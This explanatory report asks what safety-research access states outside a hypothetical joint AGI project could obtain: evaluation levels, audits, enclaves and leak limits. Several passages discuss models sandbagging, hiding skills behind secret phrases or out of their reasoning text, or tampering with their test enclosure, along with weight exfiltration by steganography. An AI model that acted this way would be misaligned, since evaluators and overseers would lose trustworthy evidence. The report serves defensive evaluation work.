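# Safety research access for states that take part in a joint AGI project without training rights

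## What is an outer-tier state, and what do current proposals offer it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do almost any intellectual work that people do, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. Private companies lead the attempts to build it, but some researchers have proposed that governments build it instead, through a joint project that several of them sponsor and oversee together. No such project exists. A small number of plans have been published, one of them with draft treaty clauses, and they tend to treat states differently. A few states, called developing members, take part in training the AI models. Others, called outer-tier states, join on lesser terms. They may pay into the project, buy its services or promise not to compete with it, but they have no part in training the models.

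An outer-tier state would have to live with the consequences of whatever the project built, and to decide how far to trust the developing members' claims that a model is safe. Safety research access could help it decide. This is access to models, information or staff that lets outsiders judge safety, as opposed to access for using or building the system.

### Some basic terms

A present-day AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time, until the model's output is close to what its developers want. Reading the weights directly reveals almost nothing, but anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals to help with weapons. Most of the plans therefore include strict protections for the weights. Developers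 also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and a series of them can show when a capability or an unwanted behavior first appeared.

People can't tell whether a model is dangerous simply by reading its weights, so they mostly rely on evaluations and interpretability research. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might ask a model to break into a practice network, or give it a chance to cheat and watch what happens. Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. This requires access to the model's internals, whereas much evaluation requires only asking the model questions and reading its answers.

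### Why a state might join without training rights

Money is the plainest reason. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, projected that the leading training run would cost about 6.6 billion dollars in 2028, up from half a billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster would cost over 20 billion. These projections may be low. The paper's notes mention that the head of the AI company Anthropic expected runs of 5 to 10 billion dollars by 2026, while the paper's projection for that year was 1.1 billion. Staying at the frontier also takes repeated runs, experiments and failures, and Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any mid-sized country could sustain that alone without something like a wartime economy.

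The developing members have reasons to keep others out of the training. With more participants, more people could steal the weights or the methods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed secrets of the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. Much of the case for a joint project also depends on there being only one. If nobody else is training a rival, the project can slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. So the plans ask states to give up large training runs and offer them something in return.

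The state that accepts has good reason to want its own judgement of safety. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that accidents and misuse cross borders, so states will feel the effects of capabilities that others develop. The developing members would also be judging their own work, with a great deal of money and prestige at stake. A state that stops training large models probably loses, over time, some of the people who understand how such models behave, and with them the ability to tell a good safety argument from a poor one. Contributing to a joint project also does not guarantee a share in its results. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but had no part in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war.

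### What the written plans contain

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most concrete terms. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a plain-English treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", a reference to the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Companies would do the training under contract. The founders, the plan's closest equivalent to developing members, would host the data centres, hold switches that could shut them down and, if the technology allows, each keep one part of the encrypted weights.

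The two groups further out are non-founding members and countries that do not join but are "in good standing". Non-founding members, possibly including China, buy equity in the project. Countries in this group get votes and may buy frontier chips, while companies get only a share of the profit. To be in good standing, a country must verifiably not have tried to train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in training) without the project's permission, and must not have attacked a member, by cyber means or otherwise. That threshold is about fifty times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, based on Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

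In return, a country in good standing may trade in AI products and buy cheap but restricted access to models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. The countries in good standing share a tenth of the project's equity, half of it split equally and half by population, and receive the profits that go with it. Each is also promised that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty and that it will have a fair share of newly valuable resources. Whether the equity carries votes is unclear, because Forethought ties votes to equity in one place and in another lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

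These terms give no state, not even the founders, a written right to evaluate a model, study its internals or read the project's safety evidence. The verification terms apply to the states, which must show the project that they are not training. The draft defines a "safe" model as one that has undergone extensive testing, but does not say who must do the testing. That definition would be the natural place to name a tester.

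An outer-tier state could still test the models it buys access to, since nothing in the draft forbids a national laboratory from running evaluations as a customer. But it could test only models that the project has already chosen to open to customers, and it would not see the weights or checkpoints. Publishing an unwelcome finding could also put the state in an awkward position, because the voting members decide both when to deploy a model and whether a country is in good standing. The state would depend on those same members for its API access and AI trade.

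The omission may not mean much. The note is openly unfinished, and MacAskill expects many of its specifics to be wrong. He seems more likely to have not yet reached the question than to have considered the right and refused it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the original Intelsat, the historical model, gave its members free access to all inventions, technical data and information. It suggests a narrower rule for AGI, with full technological access for a small group of founders and more limited access for those who join later, mainly because AGI would have far more military importance than communication satellites did. If a later drafter followed that suggestion, safety information would need its own clause, or it would be withheld along with the trade secrets.

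The other plans also don't entitle states without training rights to test the models, though this is a handful of documents and someone may have proposed such a right elsewhere. The plans do contain elements from which one could build it.

Belfield has the most to say about testing. He imagines a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the large AI companies, modelled partly on the F-35 fighter programme, whose three tiers of partner differ in what they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. The training clusters would be in the United States, under American security. A separate part of his scheme assigns evaluation to AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, and to a proposed international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could oversee the partnership itself. Membership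 in the partnership would not entitle an ally's scientists to test the project's models, though they might well end up doing so if regulators demanded tests and the institutes agreed to cooperate.

If security were good enough, the partnership could transfer a finished model's weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country, which would adapt the model and sell access at home. An outer-tier state would then have the whole model on its own soil, access that few safety researchers outside the developers could hope for. However, Belfield intends the transfer to let countries use the model rather than study it, and licence-holders would be monitored to stop them copying it or adapting it in ways that make it dangerous. A safety researcher may want to make such dangerous adaptations to find out how easy they are, so the licence would need an exception for research.

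Ho and colleagues propose an "AI Safety Project", an international laboratory devoted to safety research on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics centre. Its staff would have large computing resources and access to advanced models. Ho and colleagues note that an API is enough for developing evaluations, while interpretability research needs the weights and architecture, though perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive models. As a place for outside scientists to work, the laboratory comes closest to what an outer-tier state would want, but it would not give the state a right to access. It would recruit leading experts as individuals, and a state could not insist on sending its own. It would also need developers to agree to share their models, and they may refuse; the paper lists model access as one of the main obstacles. Working on older models may be enough to advance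 the science, but a government deciding about a model now awaiting release would learn about it only indirectly, from its predecessor.

Their "Frontier AI Collaborative", a different body, would acquire or develop advanced AI and spread access to it. Access would be a reward for states that accept rules, such as stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The authors mention that experts could use the technology to get a head start in studying threats from other AI systems. That is a safety use of a kind, but it does not treat the Collaborative's own models as a possible threat.

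The plans are vaguer about giving states information than about letting them run tests, but also a little more hopeful. Belfield expects Washington to take the decisions, with allies notified or consulted. He also thinks a joint project could hardly avoid telling its participants when a training run will start, how long it will last, and how much computing power and which datasets it will use. This is a reasonable prediction about how allies would bargain, since allies who learned nothing might not pay, but it gives a state no right to the information if the project refuses to share it. He adds that the project could reassure even hostile states by showing them redacted results of its risk assessments and evaluations. A redacted summary from the developer is better than nothing, but its readers could not check it, and an ally whose scientists received only that would be no better placed than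 an adversary. Ho and colleagues want the Safety Project to publish its safety findings for everyone.

Abecassis and colleagues reject the outer tier, at least for what they call AI bridge powers, meaning mid-sized economies with talent and computing resources but too little scale to reach the frontier alone. They argue that these countries now face dependency if they adopt American or Chinese systems and weakness if they hold back. They recommend that these countries pool their resources and train their own models. Safety research access would not address much of what worries them, because interpretability work by visiting scientists cannot stop a supplier from cutting off service, keeping its best capabilities for itself or copying sensitive data.

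Building its own model only partly answers the safety question for a state, though, because it learns about that model but remains exposed to everyone else's. The partnership would also have its own outer tier of "research partners" below the founding members. Under the proposal, members would regularly share research findings, but it leaves open what a research partner could see and gives it no right to test. The partnership may be more useful for the expertise it builds. According to the proposal, even a partnership that never reached the frontier would leave its members with people capable of serious technical work on frontier models. Without such people, a state could do little with safety research access.

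### Assurance and influence

If a treaty did include the missing clause, and an outer-tier state's scientists could test the models and examine the evidence, the state might hope to gain two separate things, assurance and influence. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence the state can check, that a system is safe enough. Influence is the ability to change what the project does because of what the state has learned.

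Access to a model and a say in decisions about it are separate, and a plan can offer one without the other. A country that bought equity in the Intelsat scheme could vote on whether to deploy a model without any right to see its test results. A researcher in the AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues could have access to a model's weights but no say in its deployment. The allies in the partnership that Belfield describes could object or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Leaving puts very little pressure on a project unless the project needs something from the state, such as Dutch chip-making machines or Canadian electricity. A state that gave up its good standing under the Forethought draft would also lose its API access and its AI trade.

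Any offer of access raises two questions. Could the state's scientists use that access to find out whether a model is safe enough? If they found that it was not, would the project have to do anything about it?

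## What kinds of access could its scientists have?

No joint AGI project exists, so the best guide to what access an outer-tier state's scientists could have is the debate over what AI companies should show outside evaluators. Companies have mostly offered black-box access, in which evaluators write prompts and read the model's outputs. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) investigates what access outside researchers need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for deeper access. In its terms, which come from software testing, grey-box access reveals some of what happens inside the model and white-box access reveals all of it.

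### From prompts to weights

A scientist who can only send prompts and read outputs can still run standard test sets, try to talk the model out of its refusals, or develop an attack on an openly available model and see whether it works on this one too. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came about in this last way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and describes some of its advantages. The results show how the system actually behaves, and the method works whatever the model's internal design. The main weakness is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so testing can show that a fault exists but not that there are none. The tester also can't separate the model from the programs around it that block dangerous requests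 and answers.

The next level of access would let scientists see the model's raw reasoning and its output probabilities. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. But the text is not a reliable record, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

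A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece. The tester multiplies the probabilities of the pieces that make up the answer. If a dangerous instruction is twenty pieces long and the model gives each correct piece a probability of 0.6, the chance of the whole instruction is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. Someone who could only read outputs would probably need tens of thousands of attempts to see it once, whereas the calculation takes a single pass through the model. However, the calculation only covers wordings that the tester thought to check.

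Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal reveals little about what a model can do. A state that could test only the public version would mostly be testing the safeguards. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and for permission to switch off the filters. They can then estimate the worst the model could do if its safeguards failed or someone stole the weights.

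Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals, and it shows how easily someone else could remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training almost completely. This matters a great deal if the project hands finished weights to licensed agencies in other countries, as Belfield suggests.

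Access to activations and gradients lets scientists study the model's internal workings. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. Scientists can use them to train a small program, called a probe, to detect whether the model internally represents some fact. They can also alter the activations midway through a computation, which sometimes exposes faults that are hard to trigger with prompts. Gradients measure how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Scientists can use them to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards.

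Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester who worries that a model panders to users' politics can only collect examples and look for bias. If no probe could detect from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. Interpretability methods are still imperfect, however, so a probe may miss information that is there.

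Finally, the project could hand over the weights. In principle, this adds little for safety research. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement called "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy it. In their comparison of techniques, copying the weights is the only thing full access allows that this arrangement doesn't. In practice, a team with its own copy could work at its own pace, with its own tools and without the project watching. It could also use the model for anything else, so the project would presumably refuse to share the weights.

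An interface of this kind is a form of structured access, which lets users perform approved operations on a model without giving them the weights. A limited version might only let scientists send prompts and see probabilities, while a generous one would come close to having the weights. Nobody has fully worked out how to build the generous version. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists outside access to models and to datasets among the open technical problems.

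The colour terms are too loose for a treaty. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning above ordinary grey-box access, while some later authors count simpler forms of fine-tuning as grey-box. A state that accepted "grey-box access" without a list of permitted operations might get very little access.

### What lies outside the model

Some of the most useful evidence is outside the model. Casper and colleagues call access to it "outside-the-box" and include training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. A scientist who knows what data went into a model can guess what it may have learned, and can check whether the data contained the test questions, which would inflate the scores. With a series of checkpoints, she can see when a skill appeared and whether it seemed to vanish after safety training, in which case the training may only have hidden it. The developer's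 code also saves a visiting team from having to search again for good fine-tuning settings, which can take weeks or months to find.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the longest list of things an auditor might see. Their table in *Frontier AI Auditing* has six categories: access to the system, information about it, records of governance, observation of daily operations, feedback from outsiders and public information. It includes logs of computer use, incident reports, board minutes, interviews with executives, attendance at meetings and even casual conversations with employees. For more thorough audits, they also want auditors to see the developer's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer, would be well placed to see many of these things.

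Brundage and colleagues want this much access because an audit can assess one model correctly and still misjudge its developer. Developers usually have many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship model is under good control and never learn about a riskier one used internally. The tested version may also differ from the one people use, since changing a filter or adding a tool can alter the risk while the weights stay the same. This problem would be severe for an outer-tier state, because a joint project might use its most capable models internally for a long time before offering them to anyone.

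Interviews can show whether people follow the written rules, which documents alone may not show. A developer may instead provide only a short statement. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This statement was of some use to METR, but it did not let METR check the internal results or learn what else they contained.

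Access of any kind is of little use without time and computing power. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find the obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. Over a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model while they work. Computing power would be a particular difficulty for an outer-tier state because, without the weights, it could not run the project's model on its own machines. Its scientists would therefore depend on the project for every long experiment.

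### How much access is enough?

The most detailed official terms are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting call it a voluntary tool in a statement on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that the obligations behind the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

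A company that signs the Code must give evaluation teams adequate access to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw output scores, reasoning text and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The company must also supply relevant information, such as training data and past test results, along with enough computing power and engineering support. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most tests.

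In addition to its own testing, the company must bring in independent external evaluators and give them the same resources. It may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their permission. A company need not use external evaluators if the model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable, or if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified.

An outer-tier state could copy many of these terms into a treaty, but it could not rely on the Code itself. Under the Code, the company appoints the evaluators, so no government can insist on sending its own. A joint project would presumably face the AI Act's obligations only if it put a model on the EU market. Much also depends on the words "as appropriate", which the Code does not define for particular kinds of access.

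Charnock and colleagues try to make the term more precise. They divide access into three dimensions (model access, model information and time) and combine these into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, reasoning text, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters that evaluators can switch off | Topics in the training data, the list of safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
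| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities and control over how the model samples its text | Also detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also full activations and gradients, and training methods that the evaluator designs | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The match is their own interpretation, and it may be too lenient. They reserve full access to activations and gradients for the top level, beyond the state of the art, although the Code lists both explicitly. A state negotiating for access would do better to cite the Code's own list.

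When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, companies were giving outside evaluators less than even the lowest level of access. Evaluators had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues also reported that no outside evaluators had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They thought companies could offer the middle level straight away without much risk to security.

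Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence the result deserves. The answer depends on access, but also on how long the auditors stay, how much of the organisation they see and whether they could detect deliberate deception. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", and they stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain:

| Assurance | Typical access and duration | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
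|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Prompts, reasoning text and output scores for several versions of one system; a few weeks to a few months | Skills that take sophisticated methods to bring out; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | Some internals, safety documents and staff interviews; months | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine any process; several years | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
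| Very high | Continuous checks on hardware and logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they thought that only limited assurance was possible right away. They expected moderate assurance to become possible within months, given some investment, and judged the highest level infeasible with the technology of the time. They call that level "treaty-grade" because it should satisfy even someone who expects the audited party to cheat whenever it can. They also doubt that competing governments would give each other deep access, and suggest that independent auditors could act as go-betweens. An outer-tier state is more of a junior partner than a rival, so the project might trust it more, but using independent auditors could still appeal to a small state with few specialists of its own.

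A team with a month of white-box access to a single model would have very good access to that model on Charnock and colleagues' scale, but it would fall well short of high assurance about the project on Brundage and colleagues' scale, because it would not have seen the other models, the training records or the people who make the decisions. The price is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since even several million dollars a year is small next to the billions that Abecassis and colleagues projected for a leading training run. Qualified staff and the project's consent would probably be harder to get.

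### An example: looking for a hidden skill

Suppose an outer-tier team suspects that a new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls power stations. The model does badly when asked to do this directly, and the team wants to know whether the model lacks the skill or has it but doesn't show it.

If the team could only send prompts and read outputs, it might give the model 300 such tasks. A single clear success would show that the skill exists. If the model failed every time, then by a standard statistical rule the team could be 95 percent confident that its success rate on similar tasks is below about 1 percent. But the rule assumes that the model will behave in the future as it did in the test. A model would also fail every task if it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or if it used the skill only after a secret phrase. The team could honestly report only that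 the methods it tried had failed to bring out the skill.

If the reasoning text contained a plan to fail, that might settle whether the model was sandbagging. The probabilities might show that the model rated the correct next step as quite likely but never chose it. If the team finds neither, it can rule out careless sandbagging, but it can't rule out that the model kept its plan out of the text.

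If a helpful-only version still fails with the filters off, the team can set aside refusal as an explanation. Either the model lacks the skill or something other than refusal training is limiting its performance.

Fine-tuning is a stronger test of the second possibility. The team could train the model on a few dozen worked solutions and then give it new problems. A sudden jump in performance would suggest that the model already had the skill, because a few dozen examples would hardly be enough to teach it from nothing. To check this, the team could train a model that it knows to be weak at such tasks on the same examples and compare the gains. If performance does not jump, the case that the model lacks the skill is much stronger, provided that the team chose sensible examples and settings.

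With access to activations, the team could look for the knowledge directly. It could show the model many examples of control software with and without flaws, and train a probe on the activations to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds on new software while the model's answers are no better than chance, the model is probably detecting flaws that it doesn't report. This would be a reason for alarm, but it wouldn't prove that the model has the full skill, because detecting a flaw is easier than exploiting one. If the probe also fails, the team has a second piece of evidence that the skill is missing. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in openly available models, which is some reason to expect them to help here.

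With a copy of the weights, the team could repeat all of this without the project's limits, but it could not draw any new kind of conclusion.

Evidence from outside the model could change the team's conclusions more than another month of testing. An earlier checkpoint might succeed at tasks that the final model fails. The project's own evaluators might have brought out the skill with a better method. The team would also need records showing that the version it tested is the one that the project uses. With all of this evidence, the team could say that it had tried every approach it knew, that the results agreed and that the project's records did not contradict them, but it could not prove that the skill is absent.

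### Three entitlements

A clause that promised "access for safety research" could mean almost any of these arrangements, so three separate entitlements would be clearer.

The entitlement to run tests would let the state's scientists run their own evaluations on the project's models, including unreleased and helpful-only versions. It would require enough time and computing power, and a rule like the one in the Code against reading the scientists' tests without permission. It should also cover fine-tuning, which the Code lists as one way to bring out a model's abilities.

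A state entitled to study a model's internals could examine activations and gradients and run experiments that alter them, through structured access or at the project's own site. This kind of access would place the greatest demands on the project's security and on the state, which would need its own interpretability researchers or a way to borrow some.

The third entitlement is to receive the project's own evidence, such as its safety case, internal test results, incident records and descriptions of training data, and to question the staff who produced them. The state's scientists could do this without using a model themselves. A state with little technical capacity would find this entitlement the easiest to use, but it would be relying on documents written by the people it wanted to check.

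The project could grant any of these without the others, and generous access of one kind would not make up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues argue, for example, that even an evaluator with the complete training data would find some hidden faults very hard to detect with prompts. If a state could get only two, tests and evidence are probably the best pair for now. Interpretability is still the least mature method, and scientists with tests and evidence could rerun a sample of the project's tests and check whether they got the same results.

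## How could a test protect the project's secrets and still be trusted by the visitors?

Under any of these entitlements, the project would host visiting scientists from the outer tier. The visits could expose the model's weights, the project's training methods, or what the project knows about the model's abilities and weaknesses. The visitors could spend a month testing a model that the project doesn't use, or one it had prepared for them. Satisfying both sides is hard because the simplest way to protect a secret is to show less, and visitors who see less are easier to fool.

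The evidence on how to do it comes from tests on company models, prototypes built with small public models, and proposals.

### What the project could lose

The weights are the most obvious target. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information on protecting advanced AI, lists the theft of models and their weights first among the things a successful attack could involve. A visitor might also make a rough copy of the model without access to its weights, by collecting a great many of its answers and training another model on them.

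Training methods are much easier to steal because a scientist can memorize them. An outer-tier state that had kept its own computing clusters could use them to break its promise not to train.

The dangerous capabilities and weaknesses are harder to keep secret because the visitors come to find them. If a helpful-only model designs a pathogen at their request, they have the design. They would also know any phrase they found that switches off a model's safeguards.

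In Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the rivals are mainly the United States and China. The authors identify four risks in joint safety research:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, since some safety techniques also make models more useful.
- It could help one rival catch up with the other.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technologies. To estimate how much damage a model could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail.
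- It could give someone an opening to do harm, such as planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues judge four areas of work against these risks. They find it easier for rivals to work together on verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system, and on common protocols. Verification mostly confirms what one side has already claimed, and protocols mostly record what both sides already know. They consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, though they don't advise against either. For example, computers provided for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model.

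The risk of evaluation work varies a lot. Building a set of test questions together, or measuring how often a model produces false or biased content, reveals little. Testing for skill at cyberattacks may reveal secrets, and a good method for drawing out a model's best performance also makes it perform better. Joint testing may also require privileged access to the models. The right to run tests therefore includes some of the riskiest work in one of the harder areas.

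Interpretability is not among the four areas. By the same criteria, it would probably be one of the harder ones, because studying a model's internals reveals a good deal about its design. The project would have less reason to fear an outer-tier state catching up than a rival doing so, but it would still have to consider who else might obtain what it showed an ally.

### From a locked room to a sealed computer

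The oldest safeguard is a room at the host's site. Visitors leave their phones and laptops outside, work at the host's terminals, and let someone check their notes before they go. This protects the weights fairly well, because nobody can memorise them. But the host can learn the visitors' tests by watching every prompt they type, and the visitors have to trust the host about what the terminals are running.

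The host could also insist on cleared staff, who have passed background checks and accept legal penalties for disclosure. Clearance is one of the few safeguards that apply to what people remember, so it matters most for training methods and weaknesses. It can't prevent all disclosure, though, because the scientists will have to report some of what they learn to the government that sent them.

Alternatively, the visitors could stay at home and submit their experiment as a program, which the host would run beside the model, returning limited results. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot in which each side first published a mock version of its secret material, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write and debug the code on the mock versions. Both sides then read the code and the rules for its use, and the code ran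 on the real material only after both had approved it.

Submitted code suits interpretability research well because the raw data are huge and the results are small. A model with 100 layers and 16,000 activations per layer would produce 3.2 megabytes of data for each small piece of text, at 2 bytes per number. A visitor who could take home a gigabyte a day would get the activations for about 300 pieces, or roughly half a page of text. But a probe that reads one layer consists of about 16,000 numbers and fits in 32 kilobytes. Visitors could train the probe where the model runs and take home only the probe or its score.

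The host still has to read the code and might learn the tests from it. The visitors still can't tell whether the host ran their program or just sent back plausible numbers. A secure enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a computer, partly solves both problems. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so even the machine's operator can't read it.

In 2026 Google used an enclave for what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One party starts the enclave, and both check a signed report of the software inside it. The model's owner then sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tests. After each side approves the other's code, the enclave runs the tests, releases the results to the agreed recipients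 and shuts down. The party that started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

Approving the other side's code is difficult when the code contains secrets. Trask and colleagues propose a solution that relies on the fact that even secret code consists of ordinary small operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. Each side may black out the sensitive parts of its code, and a program checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. If nothing on the list can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't either.

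Double-blind testing solves the visitors' problem but creates a risk for the host. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an announcement from OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software. This is acceptable for a light commercial model, but if visitors had a helpful-only model that could design a pathogen, the host would be giving them a dangerous tool and agreeing not to monitor its use. The two sides could perhaps agree on a program inside the enclave that scores the answers and destroys the text, but the visitors would then lose the transcripts, which are often the only way to tell why a model failed.

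The model might also attack the enclosure. The UK government includes damage by autonomous AI agents among the threats it wants to guard against, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced on 1 October 2026 that it had changed the security of its own evaluations and still had work to do. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its surroundings, the signed report would no longer match and the enclave would stop. That seems optimistic, because the enclave they describe measures software as it loads and would need another check to detect later changes.

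### How much could leak through the results?

Limiting how much data leaves the host's site protects the weights because they are so large. A model with 1 trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in 2 bytes, would take up 2 terabytes. If the visitors could take out at most 1 gigabyte a day, leaking the whole model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and by then it would probably be obsolete.

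The theft could take less time than this, because a thief may settle for a smaller copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) is about this possibility and discusses limits on data transfer inside the data centre as one defence. If the thief stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a leak at the same rate would take 500 days. But the host could set a much lower daily limit. Ten thousand answers of 500 words each come to about 30 megabytes. At 30 megabytes a day, even the compressed copy would take some 45 years to steal.

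A thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary results. One way is steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent one, for instance by choosing between two equally natural words to signal a 0 or a 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for a server that an attacker has taken over. A language model picks each word partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted computer that knows the seed can repeat the calculation and flag words that the model would have been very unlikely to pick. The two calculations never match perfectly because processors differ slightly, so the check has to allow small discrepancies, and the attacker can hide a little information in them.

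Rinberg and colleagues tested this on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. With the largest, they estimated that an attacker could smuggle out less than half a percent of what would otherwise be possible. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a server that sends out a terabyte a day would then take over 200 days instead of one. But their method only checks text that the model wrote, so the host would need separate limits for probes and tables of statistics that the visitors' own code calculated.

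None of this protects training ideas. A clear description of a new training method might take up two pages, or about 6 kilobytes, which a limit of a gigabyte a day would let through in about half a second. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that even with close monitoring, some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per piece of text went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per piece, sending the two pages would take about 1.6 million pieces of text, which a large test might produce anyway, while sending the 2-terabyte model would take over 500 trillion.

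The same goes for a phrase that defeats the safeguards, or the key step in making a weapon. To protect small secrets, the host has to keep them out of the visitors' reach or trust the people who learn them. It could, for example, let visitors run a standard set of operations on the model's internals without telling them how the layers fit together. In the 2024 pilot, the outside researcher could see the model's whole design, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues left the problem of hiding it for future work.

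### How would the visitors know which model they tested?

A name is not enough to identify a model. A company may change the weights, hidden instructions, filters or hardware behind a service and keep the same name, usually for ordinary reasons. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, found that it had become too agreeable and withdrew the change within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model shortly before could not tell whether their results still applied.

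They also examined a label that OpenAI attached to its answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 of these labels by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names. Four of the names included a date and were supposed to refer to a fixed version. The most stable of the six returned 37 different labels, and the least stable returned 223. An outsider therefore couldn't use the label to confirm that two tests had reached the same system. The different labels don't show that the weights changed, because the label also depends on hardware and software, and OpenAI has not published exactly what it means.

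A joint project might have a reason to cheat by showing the visitors a cautious version of the model and using a bolder one internally. The visitors could try to identify the model by its answers to a fixed set of prompts that different models answer differently. Ristea and Mavroudis cite one method that told 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy using eight prompts. A close relative of the same model is much harder to detect, and a host that knew the prompts could train the substitute to give the expected answers. The visitors therefore need evidence about the weights.

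### Commitments

The host can fix its choice of model in advance with a cryptographic commitment. It runs the weights and some secret random data through a mathematical function and gives the visitors the short string that comes out. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the host can't later find different weights that match it (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*). A sensible agreement would also have the host commit to the hidden instructions, filters and tools.

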